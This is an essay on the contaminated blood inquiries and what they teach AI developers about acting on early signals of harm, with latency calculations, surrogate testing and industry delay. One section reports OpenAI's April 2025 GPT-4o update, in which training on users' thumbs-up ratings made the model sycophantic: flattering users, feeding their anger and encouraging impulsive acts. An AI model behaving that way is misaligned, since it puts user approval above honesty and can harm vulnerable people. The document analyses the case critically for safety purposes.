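# How firms act on early signals of harm from products already in use: the contaminated blood inquiries and their lessons for AI labs

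## What happened with contaminated blood, and how AI products compare

Between the late 1970s and 1985, more than 10,000 people with haemophilia in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom contracted HIV from factor concentrate, the medicine that controlled their bleeding. Companies made it from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. American health officials first linked the medicine to AIDS in July 1982. For more than two years after that, companies continued to sell it in its original form, doctors to prescribe it and regulators to allow it.

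Three large inquiries into the safety of blood later used memos, minutes and testimony to work out who had known what and why they had waited. They left an unusually detailed account of how firms treat a signal, meaning early and incomplete evidence that a product already in use may be causing harm. AI developers also receive signals, often about products with millions of users, and have to act before anyone is sure.

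### Haemophilia and factor concentrate

Haemophilia is an inherited disorder in which the blood clots poorly because the body makes too little of one protein. Almost everyone who has it is male. The protein is Factor VIII in haemophilia A, the more common form, and Factor IX in haemophilia B. People with severe haemophilia have less than 1 per cent of the normal level and may bleed more than once a week, mostly into joints and muscles. Repeated bleeds cripple the joints, and a bleed into the brain can kill. Until the 1950s, most people with the severe form were disabled and died young.

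Treatment replaces the missing protein. Doctors first used whole blood or plasma, which contain very little of it. From the mid-1960s they could use cryoprecipitate, the part of frozen plasma that stays undissolved on thawing and holds much of the Factor VIII. Local blood centres could make cryoprecipitate fairly easily from one or a few donations.

Factor concentrate came into wide use in the 1970s. Manufacturers extracted the protein from plasma in bulk and freeze-dried it, so that a patient or parent could dissolve the powder in sterile water and inject it at home. Geoffrey Savidge, who directed the haemophilia centre at St Thomas' Hospital in London, recalled that American concentrate was easier to use than cryoprecipitate, could be kept at room temperature and was much better suited to home care. According to the Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), the report of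 the American inquiry, home infusion significantly improved patients' health and lengthened their lives. Neither patients nor their doctors wanted to return to earlier treatments.

Cryoprecipitate was less convenient than concentrate, but people could manage with it, even at home. Of 25 British centres that offered home treatment in 1975, 20 used commercial concentrate for some of it and 12 used some cryoprecipitate, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024). Edinburgh's centre preferred cryoprecipitate through the 1970s because its director worried about hepatitis, and it bought no commercial concentrate. Many patients could therefore have done without concentrate for a time, though less comfortably, despite the later argument that they could not. This is harder to argue for people with severe disease.

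### Why pooling was dangerous

Separating proteins from plasma is an industrial process, and large batches make it cheaper. American manufacturers pooled plasma from 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors per lot. If a fraction *p* of donations carries a virus and a pool contains *n* independent donations, the chance that at least one infected donation gets in is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When American blood banks began testing in 1985, 0.04 per cent of donations carried HIV antibodies. If *p* is 0.04 per cent, the chance of contamination is 0.4 per cent for a ten-donor batch of cryoprecipitate, 33 per cent for a pool of 1,000 donors, and above 99.9 per cent for a pool of 20,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the rate among people who sold their plasma in 1982 may have been quite different, and a contaminated pool did not infect everyone who used it.

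Repeated treatment increases a patient's risk even when pools are small. On the same assumptions, a year of weekly ten-donor treatments carries a risk of about 19 per cent, which is still far below the near certainty attached to one vial from the largest pools. Some people later argued that pool size hardly mattered, because a patient who needs constant treatment is exposed to many donors anyway. The Infected Blood Inquiry also rejected this argument because it ignores people who needed treatment only occasionally, and because large pools help a new virus to take hold.

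A blood donor in the Wessex region of Britain gave blood in March 1984 and was diagnosed with AIDS that autumn. All three people who received transfusions of the donor's blood contracted HIV. The donor's plasma also went into a single batch of Factor VIII concentrate, which doctors used to treat 38 people with bleeding disorders, some of whom also contracted HIV.

The danger of pooling plasma was known well before 1982. Doctors had known since the 1940s that plasma could transmit hepatitis, and in 1952 the World Health Organization recommended controlling pool size as a protection. A test for hepatitis B became available around 1970, but another form of hepatitis continued to infect most regular users of concentrate. Doctors called it "non-A non-B" until scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1988. Many haemophilia specialists believed, on little evidence, that it was mild. The Institute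 of Medicine thought doctors reacted more slowly to reports of AIDS because they were used to accepting hepatitis as a risk of treatment.

### The makers and the regulators

Four American companies dominated the trade: Alpha Therapeutic, Armour Pharmaceutical, Cutter Biological (a division of Miles Laboratories) and Hyland Therapeutics. Hyland was a division of Travenol Laboratories, which was part of Baxter, so accounts of the same decision may use any of the three names. Immuno, an Austrian company, also sold concentrate in Britain. Much of the commercial plasma came from paid donors, some of them in prison, and paid donors were more likely than volunteers to carry hepatitis.

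Britain also had public manufacturers. The Blood Products Laboratory at Elstree, north of London, and the Protein Fractionation Centre in Edinburgh made concentrate for the National Health Service (NHS) from unpaid donations. Elstree never made enough for England and Wales, and imports filled the gap. NHS pools for Factor VIII also grew, from an average of 192 donations at a smaller plant in Oxford in 1971 to 10,000 at Elstree by March 1985. Companies' pursuit of profit, the most familiar explanation of the disaster, therefore cannot fully account for it.

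In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed plasma centres and finished products, and took advice from a Blood Products Advisory Committee. A separate agency, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), watched for outbreaks and issued warnings but did not regulate products. In Britain the Licensing Authority was formally a group of ministers, but officials of the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS) did the work, with advice from the Committee on Safety of Medicines and its sub-committee on biological products.

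An early licence illustrates the standard these bodies applied. In October 1972 Duncan Thomas, a medical assessor for the DHSS, visited Hyland's laboratories and a blood bank in California. He reported very large plasma pools and donors who "do not inspire confidence", but still recommended a licence because he thought each doctor could weigh the hazard. The sub-committee agreed in January 1973, and its minutes show no discussion of hepatitis. The Infected Blood Inquiry judged the decision wrong, partly because cryoprecipitate and NHS concentrate did essentially the same job with less risk.

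### From the first AIDS reports to heat-treated concentrate

- **June 1981.** The CDC reported a rare pneumonia in five previously healthy gay men. By the end of August it had counted 108 cases of this and related illnesses.
- **July 1982.** The CDC described three men with haemophilia who had the same collapse of the immune system, and suggested that blood products might carry the cause. An adviser alerted the DHSS on the day the report appeared.
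- **December 1982.** The CDC added four confirmed haemophilia cases, and an infant in San Francisco who had fallen ill after transfusions, one of them from a donor who later developed AIDS. Alpha began to turn away plasma donors from the groups at highest risk.
- **January 1983.** A public meeting that the CDC called in Atlanta ended without agreement on any specific action. Later that month the National Hemophilia Foundation, the American patients' organisation, recommended cryoprecipitate for young children, new patients and people with mild haemophilia. For severe haemophilia its medical advisers thought the evidence too thin to recommend either product.
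- **March 1983.** The FDA told plasma collectors and manufacturers how to reduce donations from high-risk groups. It also announced its approval of a heat treatment for concentrate, a step in manufacture that inactivates viruses. Companies had developed it against hepatitis.
- **May 1983.** Hyland recalled one lot after learning that a donor to it had developed AIDS. In London, Spence Galbraith, who ran the national surveillance centre for infectious diseases, urged the DHSS to withdraw all products made from American blood donated after 1978. The DHSS did not act on his advice.
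- **July 1983.** British and American advisory committees met within a week of each other, and concentrate stayed on sale.
- **August 1983.** A British haemophilia patient died of AIDS, the first known death of its kind in the country.
- **April 1984.** American scientists announced that they had found the virus that causes AIDS. A team in Paris had isolated the same virus a year earlier.
- **October 1984.** The CDC published evidence that heat inactivates it.
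- **March 1985.** The FDA licensed the first blood tests for HIV.
- **During 1985.** Heat-treated concentrate became the general standard. Scotland had issued only heated Factor VIII since December 1984; Elstree followed by early May and Canada by July, although some older stock remained in use.

This sequence is hard to judge fairly because of latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. In late October 1984 the CDC knew of 52 Americans with haemophilia who had developed AIDS. It later estimated that about 9,465 had been infected with HIV, or 63 per cent of all Americans with haemophilia. Anyone who judged the danger by counting the sick was therefore counting fewer than one in 180 of the people already infected.

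### The toll

Between 4,000 and 6,000 people in Britain had bleeding disorders at any one time. About 1,250 contracted HIV, including some 380 children, and three quarters of those with HIV have died. Between 2,400 and 5,000 others did not contract HIV but developed chronic hepatitis C. At Treloar's, a boarding school in Hampshire with its own haemophilia centre, 122 boys with haemophilia enrolled between 1970 and 1987, and about 30 are still alive.

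Ordinary transfusions harmed more people. They infected about 26,800 people in Britain with hepatitis C between 1970 and 1991, and between 80 and 100 with HIV. The Infected Blood Inquiry attributes more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood, blood products and tissue combined. In the United States, more than 12,000 transfusion recipients contracted HIV, according to CDC figures. In Canada, more than 700 people with haemophilia contracted HIV, and tens of thousands of people contracted hepatitis C through the blood supply.

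These totals include infections from products that companies didn't make, so they are an imperfect guide to how companies behave. Transfused blood came from public or charitable services, so the 26,800 hepatitis C infections are not evidence about commercial manufacturers. Some people with haemophilia also contracted HIV from NHS concentrate, made by public employees who were not selling it.

### The three inquiries and their limits

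The American inquiry came first. The Secretary of Health and Human Services asked the Institute of Medicine, a non-profit body that advises the government on health, to examine how decision-makers had responded to the evidence of the early 1980s. The institute's committee reported in 1995. It worked from depositions, congressional hearings, internal memos, minutes and interviews, obtained largely by request. It also asked each of the main organisations to list the events it considered most important, and used the answers to build a chronology and choose what to analyse. This was a weakness, because the organisations under examination helped select the evidence.

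The Institute of Medicine also acknowledged that notes made at the time tend to make decisions look inevitable, that later knowledge makes the same decisions look foolish, and that witnesses unconsciously revise their memories. Its committee was not asked to say what people should have done, but it still concluded that it would have been reasonable in January 1983 to require blood banks to adopt two particular screening measures.

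Canada's inquiry had a single commissioner, the judge Horace Krever, who reported in 1997. He heard 474 people over 247 days and collected about 175,000 documents. Krever sent confidential notices telling 95 people, companies and governments that he might make adverse findings about them. Some challenged his right to do so, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for him in September 1997. He said he was drawing no conclusions about civil or criminal liability, and warned that his findings of fact might differ from a court's.

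The British inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Brian Langstaff, published its report in May 2024, four decades after the events. It had more than 4,000 witness statements and could follow the consequences over the longest period, but it also faced the worst losses of evidence. Documents had disappeared, and some of the officials, doctors and company staff who mattered most were dead or too ill to testify. Several who did testify remembered little beyond what the old papers prompted. The record of the Committee on Safety of Medicines' discussions is incomplete because it met in confidence. Langstaff still concluded that the disaster "could largely, though not entirely, have been avoided", a firmer verdict than the American committee reached.

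None of the three inquiries set out to study companies. The American committee focused mainly on public health decisions and Krever on the Canadian blood system, while Langstaff placed much of the responsibility on successive British governments. The reports therefore contain less evidence about what happened inside the firms than their length suggests.

### Where an AI model resembles a vial

The inquiries do not discuss AI, so any lesson an AI developer takes from them is an inference. It holds only as far as AI products resemble blood products in the ways relevant to that lesson.

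An AI model is a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into text, images or actions. Developers release models in two main ways. They can offer a hosted model, which users reach over the internet while the file stays on servers that the developer or a business partner controls. Or they can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, alter and run.

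The developer of a hosted model can change what every user gets within hours by adjusting the model, switching it off, or restoring an earlier version (a rollback). This was impossible with concentrate, because a vial that had left the factory passed through a distributor and a hospital to a patient's refrigerator or cupboard, and somebody had to go and find it. The difference between a recall, which takes back product already distributed, and a withdrawal, which only halts further sale, therefore mattered a lot for blood, though the two are nearly the same for a hosted model.

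Hosted services also produce logs, so a developer that suspects a fault can search past conversations for it, within the limits of its privacy promises and how long it keeps the data. Doing such checks regularly after release is called post-deployment monitoring. Concentrate makers had batch numbers, but these traced a product only as far as the hospital that received it. In September 1983 the DHSS knew that hospitals with no haemophilia centre, where doctors might know little about the risk, had received concentrate from the same batches as a Bristol patient who had died of AIDS. Lookback, which means tracing and informing the people who received a product later found to be unsafe, is much easier when every use is recorded under a user's account.

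An open-weight model is more like a vial of blood product. Its developer can withdraw it by taking down the official download but can't recall the copies people already have. These copies are in one way worse than vials, which expired or got used up, because the files remain usable and people pass on modified versions under new names. The blood record's lessons about acting quickly after a warning are therefore of limited use for these models, and most of the precaution has to come before release.

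The comparison also fails in other ways for both kinds of model. A contaminated lot could infect only the people who received it, whereas a fault in a hosted model is present for all its users from the first day. Contaminated blood also caused a single kind of harm, infection with a virus that spread unnoticed and, at the time, nearly always killed. Harm from AI takes many forms and depends heavily on what the user asks for and does with the answer. Some of it appears within days, while a slow loss of skill or judgement in people who rely on a model could take years to appear, though that is conjecture.

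People with severe haemophilia also depended on treatment more than most users depend on an AI model. Stopping all treatment risked crippling bleeds or death, which gave makers of concentrate such as Hyland and Cutter a serious argument for keeping it on sale. Few users of an AI model would suffer comparable harm if it disappeared for a week, so a developer that cites its users' reliance has a weaker argument, unless, for example, a hospital has built its routines around that model.

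AI developers can also usually detect near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 1983, a contaminated vial that happened not to infect its user left nothing for anyone to notice. When a safeguard stops an AI system from doing something dangerous, a developer can usually find the attempt by checking the logs. Laws on AI commonly attach reporting duties to serious incidents, which are events that cross some threshold of actual harm. The threshold varies from law to law, but near misses fall below it.

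## Judging the risk from the first few cases

The three haemophilia patients whom the CDC described in July 1982 were a tiny fraction of the roughly 15,000 Americans with the condition, but they alarmed investigators because they fitted an existing theory. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, the CDC's leading hypothesis since March had been that an infectious agent caused AIDS. Gay men and people who injected drugs were falling ill in the pattern of an earlier hepatitis B epidemic, and hepatitis B spreads through both sex and blood. If the new disease spread the same way, people with haemophilia should be among the next to catch it, because they injected a product made from the plasma of thousands of donors, and three of them now apparently had.

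### The evidence up to March 1983

Other explanations remained open that summer. Some researchers blamed amyl nitrite, a recreational drug popular among gay men. For people with haemophilia, the main rival theory was an overload of foreign protein. Concentrate contained other people's proteins besides the clotting factor, and home treatment had greatly increased the amount that patients injected, so their immune systems might have worn out. This theory was reasonable in 1982, but it did not excuse the product, because it also meant that the concentrate was making people ill. If it was right, heating the concentrate or turning away risky donors would have been useless, but returning to cryoprecipitate might still have helped.

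The San Francisco infant, whose case the CDC reported on 10 December 1982, was much harder to explain with either theory. He had taken no amyl nitrite and had not spent years injecting concentrate. He had, however, received blood from 19 donors in his first month of life, and one of them later developed AIDS. The donor had no symptoms when giving the blood, so if the transfusion was to blame, a person could carry the agent for a long time without knowing it. In the same report, the CDC said that all three of the haemophilia patients from July had died. It also described four new confirmed cases and a suspected fifth, and two of these patients were under ten.

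On 7 January 1983, Alpha announced that the evidence suggested, but did not absolutely prove, that Factor VIII concentrate had passed a virus or other agent to patients. Six days later, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that doctors needed to revise home treatment if cryoprecipitate would reduce the risk. On 29 January, *The Lancet* concluded that a blood-borne agent was the likely cause.

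British specialists heard much of this in person. On 24 January, 21 haemophilia doctors met staff of the manufacturer Immuno at Heathrow, where the virologist John Craske told them that ten Americans with haemophilia had developed AIDS and five had died. They also heard about studies of T-cells, the white blood cells that AIDS destroys. Symptom-free patients on concentrate were more likely to have abnormal T-cells, while patients on cryoprecipitate did not have these abnormalities.

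Arthur Bloom, who chaired the meeting and led the organisation of British haemophilia centre directors, wrote to Bruce Evatt at the CDC for more information. Evatt replied on 7 March that the epidemic was evolving "with a frightening pace". He now had 13 confirmed cases of AIDS in people with haemophilia and five highly suspect ones. The patients were aged 7 to 62, some had mild haemophilia and others severe, and all had used Factor VIII concentrate. About 12 other people had developed AIDS after ordinary transfusions. Preliminary data suggested that half of all Americans with haemophilia had abnormal T-cells, and that in 13 per cent the abnormality was as marked as in AIDS patients. The Infected Blood Inquiry found no evidence that Bloom showed Evatt's reply to his colleagues.

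The T-cell results were more informative than the number of cases because they covered people who were not yet ill. They were not specific to an infection, and the protein theory could also explain them. But the figure of "about half" was close to the 63 per cent of patients whom the CDC later estimated to have HIV, whereas the 13 confirmed cases were fewer than one patient in a thousand.

### Low estimates and demands for proof

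On 22 June 1983 the three main American blood-banking organisations put the risk of AIDS from transfusion at around one case per million patients. The figure did not cover concentrate, but the Institute of Medicine found that many officials in the blood banks, the plasma industry and the FDA accepted such low estimates "with little question". The organisations had presumably divided the cases known so far by the number of people transfused. That method counts someone infected in 1982 who would fall ill in 1986 as unharmed. The CDC knew of 31 people with AIDS from transfusion by January 1984 and 93 by the end of November, but more than 12,000 people had contracted HIV that way.

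Those who doubted that concentrate was dangerous reasoned the same way. They pointed out that few haemophilia patients had been diagnosed with AIDS, compared with the thousands who used the product. Bloom made this argument to patients in a statement that the Haemophilia Society, the British patients' organisation, sent to its members on 4 May 1983. He wrote that the cause of AIDS was "quite unknown", that nobody had proved blood products transmitted it, that the number of cases was small, and that he knew of no proven case among British haemophilia patients. He advised no change of treatment.

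Bloom, however, had reported a probable case among his Cardiff patients to the national surveillance centre on 26 April. The word "proven" made his statement literally defensible, but the Infected Blood Inquiry concluded that he had misled the society. Two weeks after the statement, his centre issued guidelines that kept children and people with mild haemophilia off imported concentrate. In October 1983, after the first British patient had died, Bloom still told his colleagues that nobody needed to stop using commercial concentrate because there was no proof that it caused AIDS. British ministers adopted a similar phrase, "no conclusive proof", which officials had first drafted for the Prime Minister in May.

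Some people at the CDC foresaw this problem. At the public meeting in Atlanta in January 1983, Donald Francis, a CDC virologist, tried and failed to get agreement on a deadline, or a number of transfusion cases, after which the FDA's advisers would support screening donors. PoliticsHome (2023) quotes him as asking, "How many dead haemophiliacs do you need?" Agreeing on a number in advance would at least have stopped people from raising the standard of proof with every new case. But when a disease takes years to appear, even a low number of cases is reached only years after the first infections.

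The Infected Blood Inquiry argued that once there was a real risk that concentrate caused AIDS, doctors and officials should have asked whether there was any evidence that a given product was free of that risk. Throughout 1983 there was none. They wrongly asked instead whether anyone had proved that concentrate caused AIDS. On this view, the size of a risk depends on how likely and how serious future harm is, which a count of past cases does not measure.

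A good objection is that hardly any product can be proved free of risk, and officials who act on every alarm will cause harm themselves. In 1976 the CDC urged the government to vaccinate every American against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Millions of people had the vaccine, and some died of complications that doctors attributed to it. The Institute of Medicine thought the episode had reduced the CDC's confidence and made other agencies doubt its warnings about AIDS. The Institute was also more reluctant than the British inquiry to call decisions unreasonable with hindsight. The inquiry's question therefore makes sense only once specific evidence points to the product. By January 1983 there was such evidence about concentrate, nearly half of all known AIDS patients had died, and many users of concentrate had an alternative.

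### Why a count of cases falls so far behind

The effect of latency is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that infections double every *d* years, and that everyone infected falls visibly ill exactly *L* years later. The people who are ill today are then the people who had the infection *L* years ago, and since that time the total has doubled *L*/*d* times. So

infections ÷ visible cases = 2^(*L*/*d*)

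If infections double every year and illness takes four years to appear, there are 2⁴, or 16, infections for every visible case.

Doctors could have done this sum in early 1983. American AIDS cases were doubling about every six months, and Craske had told colleagues that the disease took up to two years to appear, or on another occasion up to three. With *d* at half a year, a latency of two years gives 16 infections per case and three years gives 64. From the ten American haemophilia patients known to have AIDS in January 1983, doctors would have estimated between 160 and 640 infections. That would still have been far too low, as the ratio of more than 180 to one in October 1984 shows, but it would have been hard to call several hundred infections a small number.

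The formula rests on strong assumptions, so it can predict too few or too many infections per case. It predicts too few if some infected people never fall ill, or if doctors miss some of those who do. It predicts too many if growth slows because most people at risk are already infected, as eventually happened among people with haemophilia.

When latency varies, the first cases come mostly from people with short latencies, which makes the average latency look shorter than it is. Suppose again that infections double every year, but that half of those infected fall ill after two years and half after six. The average latency is still four years, but the ratio of infections to visible cases falls from 16 to about 7.5 because the people with short latencies show up early. They make up 94 per cent of the visible cases, so an investigator who measured latency in those cases would get an average of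 about 2.2 years.

Early estimates of latency are therefore likely to be too short, since a young epidemic has not lasted long enough for the slow cases to appear. The CDC's figures rose as the epidemic continued. In January 1983 it told the Atlanta meeting that AIDS appeared 4 to 17 months after infection. According to the Institute of Medicine, its upper limit was two years by March. In November 1984 the CDC reported intervals of up to 62 months between transfusion and diagnosis. Someone judging a new hazard should treat the longest delay seen so far as a minimum estimate of the longest possible delay.

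### The same mistake about hepatitis

Haemophilia doctors had already misjudged a slow disease in the 1970s, when many of them took non-A non-B hepatitis, later called hepatitis C, to be mild. Unlike people with hepatitis B, their patients seldom turned yellow. Their blood levels of liver enzymes, which rise when the liver is damaged, rose less, and they had fewer symptoms in the first six months.

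All of this described the early phase of the illness, but the danger came from its effects over decades. For some 25 years before tests could tell the viruses apart, doctors had known that "serum hepatitis" sometimes led to cirrhosis, liver cancer and death. When the hepatitis B virus was found, many assumed without good reason that it had caused most of the serious damage. In 1974 Alfred Prince and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that some other agent accounted for 71 per cent of hepatitis cases after transfusion, and warned that it might play a part in chronic liver disease.

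Direct evidence came slowly, partly because the surest test was a liver biopsy, which is risky in someone whose blood doesn't clot. In 1978 doctors in Sheffield reported that 77 per cent of the 47 haemophilia patients they had screened had abnormal liver tests. Biopsies on eight patients without symptoms found chronic liver disease, including cirrhosis. At a symposium in Glasgow in 1980, specialists warned that the problems would emerge in about ten years. Manufacturers also knew of the danger. In July 1981 Armour told readers of its own publication that chronic liver damage might follow in 40 to 50 per cent of patients infected through transfusion or dialysis.

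Some doctors later defended the old view as the consensus of its time. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Infected blood inquiry*, Pier Mannucci, an eminent Italian haemophilia specialist, wrote in 2003 that most of his colleagues had thought hepatitis "tolerable" because concentrate did so much good. This is a stronger defence than saying the disease was mild, since a patient might reasonably accept a serious risk in return for a normal life, but the patient would have had to make that choice. Mannucci himself had raised the possibility of silent, chronic liver damage in 1975.

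The Infected Blood Inquiry rejected the belief that the disease was mild as resting on assertion or wishful thinking. Doctors should have assumed that the virus might have the known long-term effects of serum hepatitis until they could rule this out, which they never could. The effects they could observe quickly were all favourable, and Mark Winter, a haemophilia doctor who gave evidence, thought his colleagues had been reluctant to see the problem because concentrate had brought "such spectacular benefits".

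### How AI developers look for signals

AI developers can observe a great deal quickly, and the question is whether they observe the right things. They have four main ways to look for trouble after releasing a model:

- **User reports.** People complain, or press a thumbs-down button under an answer.
- **Automated classifiers.** These are programs, often AI models themselves, that flag conversations matching a description of some problem.
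- **Sampled conversations.** Staff read a selection of real exchanges.
- **A/B tests.** The developer gives different versions of a model to different groups of users and compares the results.

User complaints, classifiers, random samples and A/B tests each miss some problems. Users rarely complain about a fault they enjoy or haven't noticed. A classifier finds only the problems someone has thought to describe. Reading a random sample works poorly for rare events. If one message in 10,000 shows a problem, a reader of 1,000 messages has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. An A/B test is the best of the four at establishing cause, provided that users are assigned to versions at random. But it detects only effects that appear during the test, in something the developer has chosen to measure.

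### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these limits with GPT-4o, a since-retired model then used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. In late April 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early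 assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI put the new version through automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious use, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what they called "vibe checks", and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

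Managers therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few people's impressions when every measurement was favourable. They released it, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

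OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, also thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. This may be too simple, because always deferring to testers could block a lot of good releases. They might feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI did not say how often that happens.

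A better reason to distrust the metrics was that they could not have detected sycophancy. People tend to like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model should score better in tests of user preference. Haemophilia patients also preferred concentrate, with good reason, but no one could tell from their satisfaction whether it was contaminated. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That resembles judging hepatitis by its first six months, though the harm from sycophancy was visible within days and OpenAI could undo the change almost at once.

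OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. The last change matters most, because it lets the company stop a launch over a weak signal without numbers to support it.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

Six months later OpenAI published figures on a more serious problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that the company's chief executive had recently put its weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's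 *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that about 1.2 million people a week showed suicidal signs and 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These are rough estimates. The categories overlap, and with events this rare, a small error rate matters a great deal. If a classifier wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would amount to 0.05 per cent of users, most of the 0.07 per cent reported for psychosis and mania, unless the company corrected for them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. The estimates can also be too low, because some people in danger never mention it to a chatbot.

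Even accurate rates would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Suicidal thoughts and psychosis occur in every population, so even a million cases among 800 million users may be no more than expected. Many of these users will have been ill before they signed up, and some may use ChatGPT because they are ill and have nobody else to talk to. By contrast, the immune collapse that the CDC saw in people with haemophilia in 1982 was almost unknown in previously healthy people, so three cases among people who used the same product were already suspicious.

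A developer would need a comparison to find out whether a model contributes to distress. It could compare the rate of distress among users with the rate among similar people who do not use the model, or compare users randomly assigned different versions. AI companies are unusually well placed to make the second comparison. OpenAI reported that its latest update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in these conversations by 65 to 80 per cent, but this measured what the model wrote, not what happened to users. The weekly rates are still useful because they show how many vulnerable people a model that responds badly would reach.

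A slow harm would be harder to find. ChatGPT went from 500 million to 800 million weekly users in about six months, a rate that doubles use about every nine months. If its use had grown at that rate for long enough, and some harm took two years to appear, the formula for infections would also apply, and for every visible case about five or six more people would be on the way to the same harm. No such harm is known, and growth of that kind cannot last, but an absence of cases after a year or two would be weak evidence of safety.

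## Paying for precautions before the cause is proved

At the end of 1982 nobody could test plasma for AIDS, because nobody knew what caused it. Makers of concentrate could still make contamination less likely by turning away donors from the groups in which AIDS was most common, or by using a surrogate test, which detects something correlated with a hazard when no test for the hazard itself exists. Either precaution would cost money immediately and exclude many healthy donors, and if AIDS turned out not to be an infection, the makers would have wasted the money.

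### Turning away donors

Alpha acted first. On 15 December 1982 its executive committee decided to stop taking plasma from the Irwin Memorial Blood Bank in San Francisco, to tell donors about AIDS, and to ask them directly whether they belonged to a high-risk group. Men had to say whether they had had sex with another man. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, the company turned away 308 gay donors in the first three weeks, and by the following summer about 800 people had withdrawn. Some blood banks that sold plasma to Alpha refused to ask the questions, and Alpha lost its contracts with them.

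The blood banks refused because they thought it insulting to question volunteers about their sex lives, doubted that people would answer truthfully, and feared shortages. Gay organisations considered the questions discriminatory. But the Institute of Medicine pointed out that the same blood banks quickly excluded Haitians, who had lower rates of hepatitis B than gay men, and that nobody gave a convincing reason for treating the two groups differently.

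Hyland, Cutter and Armour introduced their own donor screening by the end of February 1983, before the FDA asked for it. The Institute of Medicine suggested the companies feared lawsuits and did not want their products to look less safe than Alpha's. If so, competition spread this precaution through the industry in about two months.

Alpha said that it was taking "all possible steps", which was untrue. The new rules applied only to plasma it had yet to collect, and the Infected Blood Inquiry found no evidence that the company threw away the plasma that excluded donors had already given. Alpha had run its own plasma centre in San Francisco until the second half of 1982. It and other companies had recruited gay donors, whose antibodies were useful for work on hepatitis B vaccines.

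### Using hepatitis B as a stand-in for AIDS

The CDC also wanted a surrogate test for AIDS. People who catch hepatitis B make antibodies to the virus's core, and these usually stay in the blood long after recovery. AIDS seemed to spread in the same ways as hepatitis B, so a donor who carried the unknown cause of AIDS had probably caught hepatitis B too. At the Atlanta meeting in January 1983, supporters of the test said that 90 per cent of AIDS patients had the core antibody, compared with 5 per cent of volunteer donors.

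The Institute of Medicine later looked for the evidence behind the 90 per cent figure but could not find it. No account from 1982 to 1984 gave the number of patients, the method of testing or a table of results. The patients were gay men with AIDS who attended a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and they may have had hepatitis B more often than infected blood donors did.

Opponents of the test had published figures suggesting that it would detect only 25 to 40 per cent of donors with AIDS. But they had measured the antibody in broad groups, such as gay men or residents of particular districts of San Francisco, and only a fraction of these people had HIV. The antibody was bound to be more common among infected donors. Nobody in 1983 commissioned the study that would have settled the matter. A sound estimate arrived in early 1985, when the CDC reported that 62 per cent of the donors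 it had traced as sources of AIDS from transfusion had the antibody. The CDC had probably exaggerated the test's detection rate in the earlier debate. By the time the 1985 estimate appeared, a direct test was almost ready.

Even if the test found 62 per cent of infected donors, it would also have rejected many healthy ones, because about 15 per cent of plasma donors had the core antibody. If 4 donations in 10,000 carried HIV, the rate American blood banks found in 1985, a company testing 10,000 donations would have rejected about 1,500 to remove two or three infected ones, or roughly 600 for each.

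Stanford University's blood bank did better with a different surrogate. From July 1983 it checked donations for the T-cell abnormality common in AIDS patients, and over two years it discarded 586 of 33,831. It kept samples, and when an HIV test became available, 1.9 per cent of the discarded donations, or about 11, proved to be infected. Each donation usually goes to three patients, so the test may have spared about 33 people. These figures do not include any infected donations the test missed. Other blood banks objected that the test needed a costly research instrument and had to be done by hand, so Stanford's success did not prove that the whole country could have copied it.

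### How the manufacturers agreed to wait

The National Hemophilia Foundation called a meeting on AIDS for 14 January 1983. Beforehand, representatives of the main manufacturers and their trade association met to agree a strategy. Steven Ojala of Cutter recorded that they would accept surrogate testing in principle but argue for waiting until a more specific test was available. The strategy worked, and the foundation's medical advisers asked only that surrogate tests be evaluated and, "if verified", put into use, even though people at the meeting were generally willing to lose about 10 per cent of donations and pay more for a suitable test.

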